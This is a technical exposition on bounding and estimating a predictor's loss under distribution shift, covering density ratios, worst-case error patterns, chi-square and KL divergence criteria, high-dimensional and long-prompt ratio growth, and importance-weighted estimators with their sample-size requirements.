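An upper bound on deployment loss can be large because the predictor could really do that badly or because the proof is loose. To find out which, we can compute the largest average deployment loss consistent with what we know. Suppose we know every ratio $w(x)$, the loss ceiling $M$ and the training excess $\varepsilon$, but not which queries the predictor gets wrong.

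### The most damaging pattern of errors

In the worst case, the losses $\ell(x)$, which lie between 0 and $M$ and have training average $\varepsilon$, make $\mathbb{E}_P[w\,\ell]$ as large as possible. A loss of $\ell(x)$ on query $x$ adds $P(x)\ell(x)$ to the training average and $Q(x)\ell(x)$ to the deployment average, so each unit added to the training average through $x$ adds $w(x)$ units to the deployment average. The worst case therefore raises the loss to $M$ on the query with the highest ratio, then on the query with the next highest, and so on until the training average reaches $\varepsilon$.

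For the three query types with $M=1$, rare queries make up 0.0001 of training. At $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the predictor therefore reaches the allowed average training loss by getting all the rare queries completely wrong and everything else right, which gives an average deployment loss of 0.10. At $\varepsilon=0.001$, the rare queries account for 0.0001 of the allowed training loss, and the remaining 0.0009 goes to specialized queries. Their density ratio is 40.4, so this adds 0.036 to the deployment loss, for a total of 0.136. The specialized queries then have an average loss of 0.09, and the routine queries have none.

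These values equal the truncated bound at its best threshold, so no pattern of $\ell$ gives a larger average error under the new query distribution. The bound holds with equality when $\ell=M$ wherever $w>\gamma$ and $\ell=0$ wherever $w<\gamma$. The filling rule produces this pattern, with $\gamma$ equal to the ratio at which the budget runs out.

We therefore can't rule out this growth without knowing more about the errors. A predictor with a training excess of 0.001 can have a deployment excess 136 times as large. This factor is 50 at $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 1000 at $\varepsilon=0.0001$ or below. Better training lowers the worst-case deployment average but raises its ratio to the training average, because a smaller total error can fall entirely on the queries with the highest density ratios.

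If a group of queries has training probability $p$, its average loss can't exceed $\varepsilon/p$, because otherwise the group alone would push the training average above $\varepsilon$. For the rare queries at $\varepsilon=0.001$, this limit is 10, which is useless when no loss exceeds 1. Guaranteeing an average loss of at most 0.01 on them would require $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$. In general, the training average doesn't constrain the average loss on a group whose training probability is below $\varepsilon/M$.

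The worst case can be a little too pessimistic for log loss, because only queries whose answer is certain can reach the ceiling. If predictions stay between 0.01 and 0.99, the excess can reach 4.6 nats when the true probability of "yes" is 0 or 1, but only 1.61 nats when it is 0.5. If we know a separate ceiling for each query, we fill the queries in the same order, each up to its own ceiling, because a unit of budget spent on $x$ still produces $w(x)$ units of deployment loss.

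Whether a real predictor would make errors in this pattern is another matter, and depends on how its errors on different queries are related.

### The connection with hypothesis testing

Neyman and Pearson solved the same problem in 1933 for a different purpose. Suppose someone sees a single query and has to decide whether it came from training or deployment. They want to flag as many deployment queries as possible as deployment, while wrongly flagging at most a share $\alpha$ of training queries. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best rule flags a query when its density ratio exceeds a threshold, and decides at random for queries exactly at the threshold if that is needed to reach $\alpha$.

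This becomes the filling rule when we replace "raises the alarm" with "answers wrongly" and $\alpha$ with $\varepsilon/M$. The worst-case predictor fails on the queries that an ideal detector would flag as coming from deployment, so the worst case is bad when training and deployment queries are easy to tell apart. This also holds for losses between 0 and $M$, because *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) proves a version of the lemma for functions with values anywhere in an interval.

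*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) describes the problem with a curve called the *trade-off function* $f$, which gives the lowest possible share of missed detections for each false-alarm rate. The worst deployment average is $M(1-f(\varepsilon/M))$. The paper proves that $f$ is always convex, so this worst average is a concave function of $\varepsilon$. For the three query types, its graph is three straight segments with slopes 1000, 40.4 and 0.505, which meet at $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$.

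When many queries share the same ratio, the threshold can fall inside a group, as it does for the specialized queries at $\varepsilon=0.001$. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a fractional knapsack problem, in which part of the last item may be included. The paper computes how far an attacker, by altering the input, could lower the probability that a filter flags an unsafe combination of text and image.

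For Gaussian distributions the worst case has a closed form, which comes from research on such attacks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to many copies of an image, classify each copy and return the most common answer. Suppose we know only what share of the noisy copies the classifier gets right. How much could that share drop if an attacker moved the image? The noisy copies of the original image follow a Gaussian distribution $P$, and those of the altered image follow the same distribution with a shifted mean, $Q$. The worst classifier turns out to be linear, with its boundary at right angles to the shift. For a loss between 0 and $M$, a shift vector $\delta$ of length $\|\delta\|$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate, the same argument gives

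$$\max\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=M\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon/M)+\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. At $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $M=1$, the worst deployment average is 0.018 for a shift of one standard deviation, 0.14 for two and 0.46 for three.

Cohen and colleagues prove that no stronger guarantee is possible from the class shares alone, but theirs is still useful in practice. On the ImageNet photograph collection with $\sigma=0.25$, they certified correct answers for about 49% of test images against every shift of length below 0.5, or two standard deviations. With two classes, certifying an image against these shifts requires the classifier to be right on more than 97.7% of its noisy copies. They could choose the noise to suit the shifts they were worried about, but wider noise reduced accuracy on unaltered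 images, from 67% at $\sigma=0.25$ to 44% at $\sigma=1$.

### Fixed errors and an unknown deployment distribution

After training, the errors are fixed, but the developer may not know the deployment distribution. Suppose they know only that no query will be more than $C$ times as common in deployment as in training. How large can the average error in deployment be?

The most damaging $Q$ takes the queries with the largest losses and makes each of them $C$ times as common. By the time it has used up all the deployment probability, it has covered a share $1/C$ of training. The worst deployment average is therefore the mean loss over the worst $1/C$ share of training queries. This quantity is the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, familiar from finance. For a formal proof, note that for any number $t$,

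$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=t+\mathbb{E}_P[w(\ell-t)]\le t+C\,\mathbb{E}_P[(\ell-t)_+].$$

If $t$ is the smallest loss inside the worst $1/C$ share, the right-hand side is the mean of that share.

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, use this result to protect subpopulations that nobody has identified. For example, lenders in the United States generally may not ask applicants about race, so they can't check their models' losses for each racial group. A limit on the loss over the worst share covers every group at least as large as that share. If deployment queries make up a share $\alpha$ of the training mixture, then $P(x)\ge\alpha Q(x)$, so $w(x)\le1/\alpha$. A maximum ratio of 1000 therefore allows deployment to be any subpopulation that makes up at least a thousandth of the training mixture.

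The next table compares three predictors with the same training excess, $\varepsilon=0.001$.

| Losses on training queries | Worst average, $C=10$ | $C=100$ | $C=1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 on every query | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 on 1% of queries, 0 elsewhere | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 on 0.1% of queries, 0 elsewhere | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Bound $C\varepsilon$ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |

The bound $C\varepsilon$ is exact when all the loss falls within a fraction $1/C$ of training queries. If the loss is spread more widely, the worst case is smaller, and a developer who knows how the losses are distributed can use that smaller figure.

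With a limit on $\chi^2$ in place of $C$, the worst deployment average is the smallest value over $t$ of

$$t+\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-t)_+^2\big]}.$$

This is a special case of a formula that Duchi and colleagues give for Rényi divergences, and setting $t=0$ gives the uncentred Cauchy–Schwarz bound. If the predictor is completely wrong on one training query in a thousand and right on the rest, this worst case equals the centred chi-square bound, which is 0.34 at $\chi^2=115.4$.

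The losses in these formulas are expected losses for each query. Losses on single observed answers can be misleading. Suppose every patient has a 30% chance of readmission and the predictor predicts 30% for all of them. The predictor is perfect, and its expected log loss is 0.61 nats on each patient. But the observed loss is 1.20 nats for a patient who was readmitted and 0.36 for one who was not. The worst tenth of observed losses averages 1.20 nats, although no change in the mix of patients could raise the expected loss above 0.61. Patients in that tenth are selected by their later outcomes, which their descriptions don't reveal.

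Duchi and colleagues show that using observed losses instead of expected losses never makes the result smaller, and makes it larger unless the query determines the answer. Developers can fix this by collecting several answers to the same query and averaging the losses. They can't do this when each query describes a unique person, so Duchi and colleagues assume that the expected loss varies smoothly from query to query.

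### Queries that never occur in training

Errors on queries with zero training probability add nothing to the average training error. If the loss has no ceiling, the deployment average therefore has no finite bound, even if $\varepsilon=0$ and only one deployment query in a million is of this kind. If the loss is capped at $M$, the worst case is finite but includes a loss of $M$ on every such query, and further training on the same distribution does not reduce that part.

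Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2015), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, handle these queries with a separate term. They study predictors that take a weighted vote among many simpler ones, and they bound the deployment error rate by a sum. One term multiplies a measure of the training error by a moment of the density ratio, and covers only the region where training data can occur. Another term is the probability that a deployment example falls outside that region, multiplied by the worst error rate that any of the simpler predictors has there. They see little hope of estimating that error rate without extra assumptions, so in practice the user has to replace it with 1.

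Such gaps can come from a deliberate rule. Suppose a lender approves every applicant whose credit score is above a cutoff and rejects everyone else. Its repayment records contain nobody below the cutoff, however many records it has. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) discusses the analogous problem of estimating a treatment's effect when a cutoff decides who receives it. Researchers can still estimate the effect at the cutoff if they assume that expected outcomes change continuously there. By the same reasoning, the lender could use its records to predict repayment for applicants who narrowly missed the cutoff, but not for those far below it.

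If the training share of the rare queries in the three-type example falls from 0.0001 to zero, with the difference going to specialized queries, the largest ratio and $\chi^2$ become infinite. The exact worst case at $\varepsilon=0.001$ barely moves, from 0.136 to 0.14, because the budget was already large enough to make every rare query completely wrong. An infinite ratio means that some bounds have failed, but the loss at risk depends on how much of deployment the affected queries make up.

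### How ratios grow with the number of parts

The rare queries in the example make up a tenth of deployment queries and a ten-thousandth of training queries, so they are 1,000 times more common in deployment. When queries have many parts, small changes in each part can combine to produce a much larger shift.

Take Gaussian queries again, with the same standard deviation in training and deployment. Measured from the training mean, the density ratio is

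$$w(x)=\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta\cdot x}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The mean of $w^2$ under training follows from the standard formula for the mean of the exponential of a Gaussian variable:

$$1+\chi^2=\exp\!\left(\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Suppose deployment shifts each of 1,000 independent coordinates by $0.1\sigma$. The shift is hard to notice in a single coordinate, where $1+\chi^2$ is only 1.01. But across all 1,000 coordinates, the squared length of the shift is $1000\times0.01=10$ in units of $\sigma^2$, so $1+\chi^2=e^{10}\approx22{,}000$.

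The table gives the chi-square bound and the exact worst case for different numbers of coordinates when each coordinate is shifted by $0.1\sigma$, with $M=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$.

| Coordinates | Length of shift | $1+\chi^2$ | Chi-square bound | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.32\sigma$ | 1.1 | 0.033 | 0.0028 |
| 100 | $1\sigma$ | 2.7 | 0.052 | 0.018 |
| 1,000 | $3.2\sigma$ | 22,000 | 4.7 | 0.53 |
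| 10,000 | $10\sigma$ | $2.7\times10^{43}$ | $1.6\times10^{20}$ | almost 1 |

The chi-square bound overstates a real risk. With 10,000 coordinates, a predictor could be right on 99.9% of training queries and wrong on nearly all deployment queries. This can happen with a simple pattern of errors, such as being wrong whenever the average of the coordinates is more than $0.031\sigma$ above its training mean. In training, that average has a standard deviation of $0.01\sigma$, so it exceeds the threshold on about one query in a thousand. In deployment, the average is centred on $0.1\sigma$, so it exceeds the threshold on nearly every query.

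More training can help with 1,000 coordinates. At $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ the exact worst case falls to 0.056, and the chi-square bound is 0.15. With 10,000 coordinates, $\varepsilon$ would have to fall to about $10^{-29}$ for the worst case to drop below 0.1.

Changes in spread have a similar effect. *Practical and Consistent Estimation of f-Divergences* (2019) lists a formula that allows different standard deviations. If the means agree but the deployment standard deviation is 10% larger than the training one, $1+\chi^2$ is about 1.023 for one coordinate and about 6 billion for a thousand, compared with about 96 million for a thousand coordinates if it is 10% smaller. Once the training standard deviation falls to $1/\sqrt2$ of the deployment one, $\chi^2$ is infinite even for a single coordinate, because the squared ratio grows in the tails at least as fast as the training density shrinks.

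For any distributions with independent parts, Gaussian or not, the ratios and the factors $1+\chi^2$ multiply across the parts, as they did for the 100 yes/no features. If each part contributes a factor of 1.01, then 1,000 parts give $1.01^{1000}\approx21{,}000$, and 10,000 parts give about $10^{43}$. The logarithms of these factors add, a property of Rényi divergences that Cortes and colleagues use to extend their Gaussian example to products.

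A developer therefore can't examine the text and image parts of an input separately. Delattre and colleagues prove that separate guarantees for the two parts don't in general combine into a guarantee for the pair. The worst errors occur where the product of the two ratios is high, which can happen even when neither ratio is especially high by itself.

*Importance Sampling* (2015) relates the growth of the second moment to the loss of absolute continuity as the dimension increases. If the shifted Gaussians had infinitely many coordinates, the average coordinate would be exactly 0 in training and exactly $0.1\sigma$ in deployment, so the two distributions would have no queries in common. As coordinates are added, the training probability of the region where deployment queries typically fall shrinks toward zero.

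### Long prompts

A language model prompt is also made of many parts, called *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a prompt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so the prompt's density ratio is a product of token ratios.

The same product arises for responses when language models are trained with reinforcement learning. Researchers often train a model on responses that an earlier version of it wrote, and use the ratio of the two versions' probabilities to correct for the difference. *VESPO* (2026) and *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) both identify exponential growth with response length as the main obstacle. In *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), a typical token ratio of $1+\delta$, where $\delta$ is now a small number, compounds to $(1+\delta)^k$ over $k$ further tokens.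 A prompt's probability factors over its tokens in the same way, so a similar drift in each token of a long prompt would have the same effect.

One popular remedy in that field is to take the geometric mean of the token ratios, which doesn't grow with length, but the result is no longer a density ratio. *VESPO* points out that responses of different lengths can then receive the same weight even though their true ratios differ. If every token ratio is 1.01, a prompt of 100 tokens is 2.7 times as likely in deployment as in training, and a prompt of 1,000 tokens is 21,000 times as likely. The geometric mean is 1.01 for both. A developer who finds a small shift per token therefore still knows little about the shift between whole prompts.

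However, tokens are far from independent, so the true ratio can be much smaller than the analogy suggests. Suppose medical prompts are ten times as common in deployment as in training, but people write them the same way. Then every medical prompt has a ratio of 10, whether it contains 20 tokens or 20,000. The tokens that reveal the topic account for the factor of 10, and each later token contributes a factor of 1.

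Dependence can also make things worse. *Floodgate* (2020) includes a formula for Gaussians with correlated coordinates. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, the same in training and deployment, then

$$1+\chi^2=\exp\!\left(\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta\right).$$

Suppose 1,000 coordinates each shift by $0.1\sigma$, and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. If all the shifts are upward, $1+\chi^2$ is only 1.02, compared with 22,000 for independent coordinates, because correlated coordinates often rise together in training. If half of the coordinates shift up and half shift down, $1+\chi^2$ is about 490 million, because the two halves rarely move apart in training. Similarly, a text prompt can combine familiar words in an unfamiliar way.

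### What a limit on the ratio requires

*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that it is a strong assumption that the largest ratio is moderate when queries have many parts.

D'Amour and colleagues study how to compare people who received a treatment with people who did not, when treatment was not assigned at random. Many statistical methods for this require *strict overlap*, which means that, given everything recorded about a person, the probability that they were treated lies between $\beta$ and $1-\beta$ for some fixed $\beta$, such as 0.1. (They write $\eta$ for this limit.) To apply this to queries, we can mix equal numbers from training and deployment. With $\beta = 0.1$, strict overlap means that nobody could be more than 90% sure which source a given query came from. By Bayes' theorem, this is equivalent to every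 density ratio lying between $1/9$ and 9.

Under this condition, D'Amour and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}\le(1-2\beta)\log\frac{1-\beta}{\beta},$$

which is 1.76 nats at $\beta=0.1$. The number of parts in a query doesn't appear in the formula. But KL is also a sum with one term for each part, where each term measures how much that part differs between the two distributions given the parts before it. None of the terms is negative. If a query has 1,000 parts, they have to share 1.76 nats, so the average term is at most 0.00176. As the number of parts grows, the average term must go to zero.

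The upper limit $w\le C$ alone ensures that KL is at most $\log C$. So even if the largest ratio is 1000, KL is at most 0.0069 nats per token in a prompt of 1,000 tokens.

These limits on KL are necessary for a moderate ratio but far from sufficient. Suppose a query has 1,000 independent yes/no features, each present half the time in training, and all become more common by the same amount. A total KL of 1.76 nats would allow each feature's frequency to rise to about 53%. But keeping every ratio between $1/9$ and 9 allows a rise to only about 50.1%, because the ratio for a query with all or none of the features is a product of 1,000 factors.

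Strict overlap also requires the average feature values in training and deployment to be close. With 1,000 uncorrelated numerical features, each with a standard deviation of 1, strict overlap at $\beta=0.1$ limits the average difference between training and deployment means to 0.084. Strong correlation loosens this limit. If every pair of features has a correlation of 0.5, the limit is about 1.9 standard deviations, which is hardly a restriction. *A First Course in Causal Inference* presents a version of this result and remarks that highly correlated features are partly redundant, so there are effectively fewer of them.

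D'Amour and colleagues also show that under strict overlap no classifier can tell the two groups apart with an accuracy above $1-\beta$. If a developer finds a classifier that separates equal numbers of training and deployment queries with more than 90% accuracy, the ratios can't all lie between $1/9$ and 9. But low accuracy doesn't show that the ratios are bounded. For two Gaussians whose means differ by $0.1\sigma$ in a single coordinate, the best possible classifier is right 52% of the time, yet the ratio has no upper limit.

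One option is to drop the queries whose ratios are too large, but this may leave very few. D'Amour and colleagues show that the share of the mixed queries with ratios in the acceptable range is at most the error rate of the best classifier divided by $\beta$. If the best classifier is right 99% of the time and $\beta=0.1$, at most a tenth of the queries remain.

Researchers who compare treatments record many details about each person to keep hidden differences between the groups from distorting the result. But the more they record, the better those details predict who was treated, and the less the groups overlap. Adding dates and other context to a predictor's queries creates the same tradeoff.

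An important exception arises when the shift acts only through a low-dimensional summary of the query, such as its topic. Training and deployment queries with the same summary then have the same distribution, so a query's density ratio equals that of its summary, however many other details the query contains. The medical prompts and the three query types are both examples. D'Amour and colleagues show that the summary need not be visible in the query. If the shift acts through a hidden property of the user, such as their profession, a query's ratio is an average of the ratios for the professions its user might have, so it can't exceed the largest of them.

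This exception requires an assumption about how the shift arose instead of one about the ratio, and the new assumption must hold exactly. Suppose medical prompts are ten times as common in deployment as in training, but the new users also phrase things slightly differently, so that each token contributes an independent factor of 1.01 to the mean squared ratio. Medical prompts of 1,000 tokens then contribute 21,000 times as much to $1+\chi^2$ as they would if only the topic mix had changed.

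## Estimating deployment loss from weighted training queries

The worst-case bounds use only the average training loss, so they must allow for errors being concentrated on the queries with the highest density ratios. A developer who can score the predictor on individual queries can often do better by estimating the average deployment loss directly, weighting each training query's loss by its density ratio. We assume that the developer knows $w(x)$ for every query, although in practice they usually have to estimate it.

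### The weighted estimator

Draw $n$ queries $x_1,\dots,x_n$ independently from the training distribution $P$. They should be fresh queries, because a predictor can do unusually well on the ones used to fit it. The weighted estimate of the deployment average is

$$\hat R=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,\ell(x_i).$$

By the change-of-measure identity, each term has mean $\mathbb{E}_P[w\,\ell]=\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]$, so the estimate is unbiased for any $n$. Write $R$ for $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]$. The terms are independent, so the variance is

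$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R)=\frac1n\left(\mathbb{E}_P[w^2\ell^2]-R^2\right)=\frac1n\left(\mathbb{E}_Q[w\,\ell^2]-R^2\right).$$

The variance is large when the predictor makes errors on deployment queries with high density ratios.

Developers usually see one answer per query rather than the expected loss $\ell(x)$. Under covariate shift, $w(x)$ is also the density ratio for query-answer pairs, so weighting the observed losses by $w(x)$ gives an unbiased estimate of the average deployment loss. For log loss, the average deployment loss is at least as large as the average excess.

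On the same three query types, a predictor might have a loss of 1 on rare queries, 0.01 on specialized ones and 0 on routine ones. Its training average is only 0.0002, but its deployment average is 0.104. With 10,000 training queries, the standard deviation of $\hat R$ is 0.10, about as large as the deployment average that $\hat R$ estimates. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.01 would take a million training queries.

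### Dividing by the total weight

Sometimes the developer knows the density ratio only up to a constant factor. The *self-normalized* estimate still works, because the constant cancels:

$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_i w(x_i)\,\ell(x_i)}{\sum_i w(x_i)}.$$

The self-normalized estimate is slightly biased because it is a ratio of two random quantities. The bias typically shrinks like $1/n$ and the standard deviation like $1/\sqrt n$, so the bias hardly matters for large samples. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, gives the approximate variance as $\frac1n\mathbb{E}_P[w^2(\ell-R)^2]$.

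Neither estimator is always more precise. If the loss is the same on every query, $\tilde R$ equals that loss, while $\hat R$ still varies with the average weight in the sample. For the predictor above, self-normalizing reduces the standard deviation only from 0.10 to 0.09. For a predictor that is right on rare queries and wrong on all others, it raises the standard deviation from 0.04 to 0.09.

For losses between 0 and 1, a result in Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, implies that the mean squared error of $\tilde R$ is at most $(1+\chi^2)/n$, whichever queries the predictor gets wrong. In the example, the root mean squared error is therefore at most 0.108.

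### Effective sample size

The *effective sample size* is the number of queries drawn from deployment itself that would give the same precision as the weighted sample. The usual approximation is

$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{n}{1+\chi^2},\qquad\text{estimated from the sample by}\qquad \frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

The sample formula follows if we treat the weights as fixed and assume every loss has the same variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of the weighted average is then $\sigma^2\sum w^2/(\sum w)^2$, which is $\sigma^2$ divided by the effective sample size. For 10,000 queries of the three types, the first formula gives an effective sample size of $10{,}000/116.4\approx86$. Rejection sampling, which keeps each training query with probability $w(x)/C$, would produce a true deployment sample but keep only about 10 queries.

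Losses and weights can be closely related. For the example predictor, the loss on a single deployment query has a variance of 0.089 and the weighted estimate has a variance of 0.010, so averaging the loss over nine deployment queries would be as precise as the weighted estimate. The nominal figure of 86 is far too high because the errors fall on the queries with the largest weights.

Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace the formula to a 1992 technical report by Augustine Kong and list the approximations behind it. The formula doesn't include the loss, so it gives the same value for an easy estimation problem and a hopeless one. With no shift, for example, every weight is 1 and the effective sample size is $n$, but 10,000 queries are still too few to estimate accurately the rate of an error that occurs once in 10,000 queries. The sample version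 always lies between 1 and $n$, so it can't reveal an infinite variance. In the paper's experiment with two Gaussians of equal spread, it overestimated the true effective sample size in every case, and by more as the means moved apart.

The effective sample size can also be too pessimistic. Owen estimates the probability that a software project with ten tasks of random length takes more than 70 days. He first simulated projects with every task four times as long on average, then reweighted them to correct for the change. From 10,000 simulated projects, the effective sample size was 4.9, and a single project had 43% of the weight. Lengthening only the four tasks on the critical path worked better. With 200,000 projects, the effective sample size was 7,470, only about 4% of the sample, but the variance was about 1,200 times lower than without importance sampling because the simulation produced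 many more projects that took over 70 days.

### Guarantees from a finite sample

Cortes and colleagues prove limits on how far the weighted estimate can fall below the true deployment loss. Suppose that losses lie between 0 and 1, that the largest ratio $C$ is finite, and that the developer chose the predictor before drawing the $n$ queries. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R\le\hat R+\frac{2C\log(1/\delta)}{3n}+\sqrt{\frac{2(1+\chi^2)\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

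This follows from Bernstein's inequality, which bounds the error of an average using the variance and the largest possible value of one term. Here the variance is at most $1+\chi^2$, and no term exceeds $C$. For the three query types with $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the two added terms are 0.20 and 0.26. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the largest value, would add 13.6 instead. With a million queries, the two Bernstein terms total 0.028.

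If the developer uses the same queries to choose among $N$ predictors, $\log(1/\delta)$ becomes $\log(N/\delta)$. With a million queries and a million candidates, the added terms total 0.074.

Cortes and colleagues also give a lower bound. If $n\ge C^2/\chi^2$ and the candidates include one with a loss of 1 on every query, then with probability at least $2/41^2$, or about 0.1%, the estimate for some candidate is wrong by at least $\sqrt{\chi^2/(4n)}$. For the three query types and 10,000 queries, this error is 0.054. The probability doesn't shrink as $n$ grows, so no general guarantee can avoid an error that scales as $\sqrt{\chi^2/n}$. The candidate that is always wrong has a true loss of 1, and its estimated loss is the mean weight, so the lower bound comes from the variation in the mean weight alone.

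When $C$ is infinite, Bernstein's inequality no longer applies, but Cortes and colleagues show that a finite $\chi^2$ is enough. Let $p$ be the *pseudo-dimension* of the candidates' loss functions, a measure of how flexible they are as a group. If the weights are never zero, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate satisfies

$$R\le\hat R+2^{5/4}\sqrt{1+\chi^2}\left(\frac{p\log(2en/p)+\log(4/\delta)}{n}\right)^{3/8}.$$

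Apart from the logarithm, the added term falls like $n^{-3/8}$, so halving it takes about 6.3 times as many queries instead of four. For Gaussian queries shifted by one standard deviation, with $p=10$, $\delta=0.05$ and a million queries, the added term is 0.14. For a shift with the same $\chi^2$ as in the three-type example, it is 0.91, which is too large to be useful.

*Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) explains why the bound has an exponent of $3/8$ instead of the usual $1/2$. The proof first shows that deviations larger than $\epsilon\sqrt{2-\log\epsilon}$, measured in units of the root mean square, have a probability of order $e^{-n\epsilon^2/4}$. Cortes and colleagues then replace $\epsilon\sqrt{2-\log\epsilon}$ with a multiple of $\epsilon^{3/4}$ to make the formula readable, which changes the exponent. They note that a less readable version of the bound converges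 faster.

### What happens when the variance is infinite

Cortes and colleagues illustrate why a finite $\chi^2$ matters with an experiment in the plane. Points inside the unit circle are positive and all others are negative. The training distribution is an even mixture of two Gaussians centred at $(0,0)$ and $(2,0)$, and the deployment distribution is an even mixture of two Gaussians centred at $(0,0)$ and $(0,2)$. The learner considers only lines tangent to the circle and picks the one with the lowest weighted training error.

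They repeated this 40 times for each sample size. When the training standard deviation was 0.75 times the deployment standard deviation, the error fell fairly quickly as the sample grew. When the ratio was 0.3, the average error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training points, and the error varied widely between runs. The weights are unbounded in both cases, but $\chi^2$ is finite only in the first.

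For example, suppose the training and deployment distributions are one-dimensional Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviations 1 and 10. The most extreme of $n$ training points lies about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ from the centre, and its weight is of order $n^{0.99}$. With 10,000 points, it lies about 4.3 from the centre and has a weight of about 900, while a point at the centre has a weight of 0.1. Minimizing weighted error therefore prioritizes fitting a few extreme points. Even these points provide little information about deployment, where two thirds of queries lie more than 4.3 from the centre.

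If both standard deviations are 1 and the means are far apart, nearly every weight in the sample is close to zero. The weighted estimates of the probability of any event and of its complement are then both close to zero. Dividing by the total weight makes the two estimates add up to 1, but the largest weight usually makes up most of that total, so the estimates depend mainly on one query.

### How many queries are enough

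Extremely rare queries with enormous weights can dominate the variance, so the variance can exaggerate the required sample size. *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) instead studies the average absolute error and finds that the required sample size is roughly $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ when $\log w$ varies little among deployment queries.

If $\log w$ stays close to its mean under deployment, KL, then a typical deployment query has a density ratio $w$ near $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$. But $w$ averages 1 over training queries, so at most a fraction $1/a$ of them can have $w \ge a$. A training sample much smaller than $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ therefore probably contains no query with a ratio typical of deployment.

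Their theorem makes this precise. If $n=e^{\mathrm{KL}+t}$ for some $t\ge0$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\hat R-R|\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell^2]}\left(e^{-t/4}+2\sqrt{\Pr\nolimits_Q\!\left[\log w>\mathrm{KL}+t/2\right]}\right).$$

In the other direction, let $\bar w$ be the mean weight in the sample, which should be close to 1. If $n=e^{\mathrm{KL}-t}$, then for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr[\bar w\ge1-\delta]\le e^{-t/2}+\frac{\Pr_Q[\log w\le\mathrm{KL}-t/2]}{1-\delta}.$$

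With too few queries, then, the mean weight is probably too low. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, reaches a similar conclusion from a limit on how uneven $n$ weights can be. The KL divergence between the normalized weights and equal weights is at most $\log n$, and the chi-square divergence is at most $n-1$, with both maximums reached when one query has all the weight. A sample therefore can't reproduce the KL divergence between $Q$ and $P$ if $n$ is well below $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, or the chi-square divergence if $n$ is well below $1+\chi^2$.

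The two criteria can differ greatly. For a Gaussian shift of about 3.2 standard deviations, which has a KL of 5 nats, $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ is about 148 and $1+\chi^2$ is about 22,000. However, $\log w$ has a standard deviation of 3.2 nats in deployment, so allowing just one standard deviation either way widens the KL criterion to a range of about 6 to 3,500 queries. 148 queries are too few, because only one training query in 148 lies more than 2.5 standard deviations in the direction of the shift, while three quarters of deployment queries do. Even with 22,000 queries, 23% of deployment queries lie beyond the point that only one training query in 22,000 exceeds.

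KL becomes more informative for larger shifts. At 500 nats, the standard deviation of $\log w$ is 32, so weights within one standard deviation of the mean on the log scale range from $e^{468}$ to $e^{532}$, while $1+\chi^2$ is $e^{1000}$. All of these values are too large to be useful, but $1+\chi^2$ exceeds the top of the range by a factor of $e^{468}$, whereas the range itself spans a factor of $e^{64}$.

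The KL criterion fails in the three-type example, where $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ is about 6 but six training queries would usually all be routine. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because $\log w$ is far from concentrated, at $-0.7$ for routine queries and 6.9 for rare ones. The rare queries count toward the probability in the upper bound until $n$ reaches about 160,000. The constants are also loose. Owen calculates that the self-normalized version of the theorem needs $6.55\times10^{12}$ times $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ samples to guarantee an error below about 5% with 95% confidence. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to optimize these bounds.

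In *Beyond exponential tilting*, Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) apply both criteria to the simulation of rare events in noisy systems. In one example, they estimate the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds a threshold by sampling from a Gaussian with half the variance. The estimate has infinite variance, but the KL divergence is finite. For a threshold of 2, the KL divergence is 6.3 nats, which suggests about 550 samples. They emphasize that with far fewer samples than $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, the estimate will probably be well below the true probability, because the sample lacks the points with most of the weight.

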